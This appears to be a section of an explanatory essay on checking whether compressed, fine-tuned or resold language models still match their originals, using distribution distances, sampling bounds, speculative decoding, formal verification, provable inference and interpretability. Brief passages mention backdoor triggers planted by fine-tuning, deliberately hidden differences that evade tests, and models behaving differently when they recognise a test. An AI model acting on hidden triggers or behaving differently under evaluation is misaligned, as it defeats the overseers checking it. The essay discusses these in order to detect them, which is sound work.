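Language models choose their words partly at random, which the original W-method doesn't allow for. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to machines that may move to any of several next states and machines whose transitions have whole-number weights, but its theorems still need a fault domain.

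### What would limit the changes to a language model

A language model with a maximum prompt length is technically a finite machine, but it has too many possible prompts to test them all. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. A useful limit would have to resemble Vaandrager and Melse's. For example, a developer might assume that if compression has changed the model's behavior anywhere, the change will show up within two turns of a tested conversation. Nobody has a good argument for that assumption yet, and a weakness that appears only after twenty turns of persistent questioning would violate it.

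Rounding does limit how far each weight can move. If the available values lie 0.05 apart, no weight moves by more than 0.025. To use this limit, the developer would need a theorem showing that a small change in every weight produces only a small change in every answer. General bounds on that change are very loose because they have to assume that errors reinforce each other from layer to layer. If each of 80 layers could double the error, the bound would grow by a factor of about 10²⁴. The actual effect is usually far smaller, but it depends on how the errors are arranged, as Masud and Shefa found when they shuffled them.

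Fine-tuning lacks even this limit. A developer can restrict how far the weights move, but the training examples may still teach the model to behave differently after a trigger phrase, so the fault domain has to include combination locks.

### Comparing whole distributions

A developer can compare the probabilities that two versions of a model give to every possible continuation of a prompt, instead of scoring their answers. Suppose the reference model continues a prompt with "no" 70% of the time, "yes" 20% and "perhaps" 10%, and the compressed model does so 65%, 22% and 13% of the time. Half the sum of the differences is (5 + 2 + 3) ÷ 2 = 5 percentage points. This is the total variation distance, and the two models' probabilities for any set of continuations can't differ by more than this.

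If the distance between two versions' complete answers to a prompt is 0.001, the chance of any event in the answer, such as flattery, a security hole or an unexpected mention of owls, differs by at most 0.1 percentage points. A developer could therefore rule out a large change in a trait that nobody had thought to test for.

However, the bound applies only to the prompts the developer has compared, and it limits the absolute change in a probability, not the relative change. With a distance of 0.001, a harm that used to occur once in a million answers could now occur about once in a thousand. To rule out a doubling, the distance would have to be below one in a million. If the distance of 0.001 is an average over prompts, the two versions could have identical answer probabilities on 999 of 1,000 prompts and no possible answers in common on the last.

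A developer can't directly measure the distance between two versions' probabilities for complete answers, because there are too many possible answers. The developer can instead compare their probabilities for the next token. Small distances at each token can add up, so a distance of 0.001 per token could become as large as 0.5 over a 500-token answer.

Compression reports more often give the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of ln(p/q) over the reference model's outputs, where p and q are the probabilities that the reference and compressed models give to an output. Pinsker's inequality converts it into a bound on the total variation distance V:

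V ≤ √(KL / 2)

For example, a divergence of 0.02 means that the distance is at most 0.1. The divergences of successive tokens add up to the divergence of the whole answer, so the inequality gives a useful bound for long answers if the two versions are extremely close. At 0.00002 per token, a 500-token answer has a divergence of 0.01 and a distance of at most about 0.07.

Compressed models are usually much further from their originals. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) reports a median divergence of 0.108 per token for simple 4-bit rounding. At that rate, the divergence over 500 tokens totals 54. Pinsker's inequality then gives an upper bound of about 5 on the total variation distance, which is useless because that distance cannot exceed 1.

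### How divergence relates to changed words

Felicio studied 802 altered copies of 19 open models. Most of the alterations rounded or removed weights. Each copy read the same text as its original, and Felicio compared their predictions for the next token at every position. The share of positions at which the model's first choice changed was close to the average total variation distance. The ratio between them had a median of 1.05 and lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average distance of 0.03 therefore means that about 3% of first choices change. (These are not the flips that Dutta and colleagues counted, because a different word need not make an answer right or wrong.)

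The ratio held up fairly well in tests that Felicio registered in advance. It stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for eight models on computer code, which the main study had not included. But for one of three new models, it fell to 0.91 on code.

Felicio also proves a weaker relation that always holds. Compression can change the first choice at a position only if the distance there is at least half the gap between the probabilities of the reference model's first and second choices. If those probabilities are 70% and 20%, the distance must be at least 25 points. For the first choice to change, the old one's loss in probability and the new one's gain must add up to at least the gap, and neither can exceed the distance.

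This proof allows many more changes than Felicio observed, apparently because compression disturbs a model's predictions much as random noise would. Fine-tuning and distillation shift a model's predictions in particular directions, and the study tested neither, so a developer can't assume the same ratio for them.

KL divergence is less reliable for comparing results from different reports. Felicio compared pairs of copies, from different models and texts, whose rates of changed choices differed by at least 10%. The copy with the smaller KL divergence had more changed choices in 11% of the pairs, compared with 1% for total variation distance.

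The main cause is averaging. Suppose one text has a divergence of 0.01 at each of its 100 tokens, and another has a divergence of 1 at one token and zero at the other 99. The average is 0.01 in both texts. But the chance of a changed choice grows roughly with the square root of the divergence, so the first text will have about ten times as many changes (100 × 0.1 against 1 × 1).

Neither KL divergence nor the number of changed choices shows how much the changes matter. Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from Gemma 3 4B that produced the same KL divergence on school mathematics problems and nearly the same number of changed choices. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other raised it by 4.8. Divergence is therefore another surrogate for how well a model works, and not an especially good one. It may be more useful for finding the prompts on which two versions differ most,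 so that people can read those answers first.

### Bounding a failure nobody has seen

When a failure is rare, a developer may see none in testing. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n conversations without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For example, 3,000 conversations without a failure support a claim that the model fails less than once in 1,000.

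Three thousand conversations without a failure don't show that a model fails less than once in 10,000, because a model with that failure rate would get through them about 74% of the time. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes 3 million conversations without a failure. A single failure among them raises the upper bound on the rate by more than half, to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of conversations. The test conversations must also be a random sample of the ones users will have.

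The same rule applies to distances. Suppose a developer compares two versions on 30,000 randomly chosen prompts, and the distance between complete answers never exceeds 0.01. The developer can then be 95% confident that the distance exceeds 0.01 for fewer than one prompt in 10,000. So, averaged over all prompts, the probability of any outcome has changed by at most about 1 percentage point.

This bound covers outcomes nobody has listed, which no set of benchmark scores can do, but it is far too loose for a one-in-a-million harm. Typical 4-bit compression also produces much larger distances than these. If someone has deliberately hidden a difference between two models, every efficient black-box test may miss it.

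### Changes that can't affect the answers

A developer who wants a faster model can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a change that provably preserves the output probabilities. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the original model checks them all at once, which takes less time than generating them one by one. A rule then accepts or replaces each token so that the output probabilities stay the same as the original model's.

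Suppose the original model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, while the draft model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%. The rule always accepts a proposed "no", because the draft model proposes "no" less often than the original would. It accepts a proposed "yes" with probability 60/80, or 75%, and otherwise replaces it with "no". Users then see "yes" 0.8 × 75% = 60% of the time and "no" the other 40%, the same as with the original model alone.

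In general, if the original model gives a token probability p and the draft model gives it q, the rule accepts a proposed token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model proposes too rarely, in proportion to the shortfall p − q. The overall chance of accepting a proposal is 1 − V, where V is the total variation distance between the two models' predictions. In the example, V is 0.2, so the rule accepts 80% of proposals. A bad draft model makes the system slower but doesn't change the distribution of answers.

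This is much stronger evidence than any set of matching scores. Because the distribution of answers is the same, it covers every prompt and every outcome that depends only on the text of the answers, including traits nobody has named. A developer with a compressed model could use it as a draft model for the original instead of as a replacement. In Felicio's tests, speculative decoding made models up to 2.48 times as fast. But the developer has to keep both models in memory, so this won't help someone who compressed the model to fit it on a laptop.

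The proof assumes that the software follows the rule. A developer who accepts more of the draft's proposals than the rule allows, to gain speed, gives up the guarantee, and a programming error can also break it.

Some researchers therefore check the software itself. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes tools that run two implementations side by side and compare their intermediate results, allowing for small rounding differences. These tools are good at finding mistakes but can't prove that there are none. Other tools try to prove that two programs are equivalent by transforming one's calculations into the other's through steps that preserve the result, as a student might show that 2(x + 3) equals 2x + 6.

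### Proving that two networks are close

Compression changes a model's calculations, so a proof would have to show that the outputs stay close for every input in some range. Calculating the difference between the two networks' outputs directly can give a tighter limit than working out each network's range of outputs separately. Suppose the original calculates 2x and the compressed version calculates 1.9x, for any x between 0 and 1. The difference is 0.1x, which is never more than 0.1. The separate ranges are 0 to 2 and 0 to 1.9, so on this information alone the outputs could differ by as much as 2.

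Differential verification uses this idea and tracks the difference between two networks layer by layer. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a method by Teuber and colleagues that uses geometric shapes called zonotopes to enclose the possible values of each network and of the difference between them. When the two networks are identical, the method correctly finds a difference of zero, whereas bounding each network separately would leave a wide range of possible differences.

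Neural networks are hard to verify because they also contain nonlinear steps, such as the common one that replaces every negative number with zero. A verifier usually encloses the possible results of such a step in a slightly larger shape. The excess builds up over many layers, and the final bound may be too wide to be useful. The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the problem into cases, for example by whether a number is positive or negative, and can keep splitting until the bound is tight enough. But the number of cases can double with every split.

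Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, reduce the number of splits by choosing cases according to the difference between two calculations. They tested their method on 817 problems about a single network given two similar inputs, which is closely related to comparing two networks. The networks recognised digits, small photographs and traffic signs, or advised aircraft on avoiding collisions. The standard networks for the aircraft task have about 13,000 weights each, so a language model with 70 billion weights is more than five million times larger.

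Proofs also have to account for how computers round numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose program verifiers on neural network code, including this rounding. The verifiers did well on individual components but solved fewer than 10% of the problems on whole networks. *SimCert* (2026) aims for a weaker guarantee, that a compressed network will probably behave like the original.

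Larger proofs would still leave two difficulties for language models. A verifier needs a precise description of the inputs to cover, which is easy to write for "all images within this range of brightness" but hard for "all requests for help with a weapon". It also needs a limit on how much the outputs may differ, and even a limit of 0.001 in probability is too loose for the rarest harms.

### Checking which model is answering

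A certificate of equivalence is useful only if users get the model it describes. People who use a model over the internet usually can't see its weights, and a company reselling access might quietly substitute a cheaper version.

Users can test for this statistically if the original weights are public. They collect answers from the service and from their own copy of the model, then measure whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources. Shuffling the source labels many times shows how large a difference chance would produce. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin applied such a test to 31 commercial interfaces for Llama models and found that 11 gave answers detectably different from those of the weights Meta had released. This does not show that the other 20 were equivalent, since a test on a limited number of answers can miss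 small differences.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) proposes using cryptography instead. The provider commits in advance to a particular model, then supplies a mathematical proof that this model produced a given response. The proof would show which model answered, even if a substitute gave equally good answers.

The proofs still take a lot of computation. Anthropic's prototype needs 70 to 95 times as much as producing the answer alone, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. A provider might prove only one answer in 1,000, chosen at random after the answers have been sent, which would add 7% to 10% to its computation. That would catch a provider who regularly substituted another model, but not one who did so for a few selected users.

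A proof that two models have identical weights is useful because an earlier safety assessment of one can then apply to the other without any surrogate, provided both run with the same software and instructions. It doesn't help with the compressed model in the opening example, whose weights are known to differ from the original's.

### Looking inside both models

A developer who has both models' weights can also compare how the models process a prompt. This could reveal a difference that their answers don't show, for instance if both refuse a request but one does so only because it has recognised a test. Such comparisons are becoming more important as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities.

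*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a promising tool for translating a model's activations into ordinary language. It uses two copies of a model, trained together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. A good reconstruction shows that the description carried much of the information. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool found cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

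The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, so a description can be informative and still mislead a reader. Comparing two versions of a model adds another source of error, because a translator trained on the original may describe the modified version inaccurately. The developer then can't easily tell whether the model's reasoning has changed or the translation has got worse.

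In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Lindsey wrote that tools that translate activations were more tractable and that Anthropic was already building monitors on them, but that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. Until they are more reliable, a certificate of equivalence shouldn't rest mainly on them either.

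Cammarata is more optimistic about full explanations. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts, and that they can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. He calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, developers could compare a compressed model with its original neuron by neuron and learn which differences matter, as pharmacologists do with the sugars on an antibody. They could first try this on the nine compressed versions in Kadadekar's audit that kept their quality but refused far less, since four simpler probes failed to identify them.
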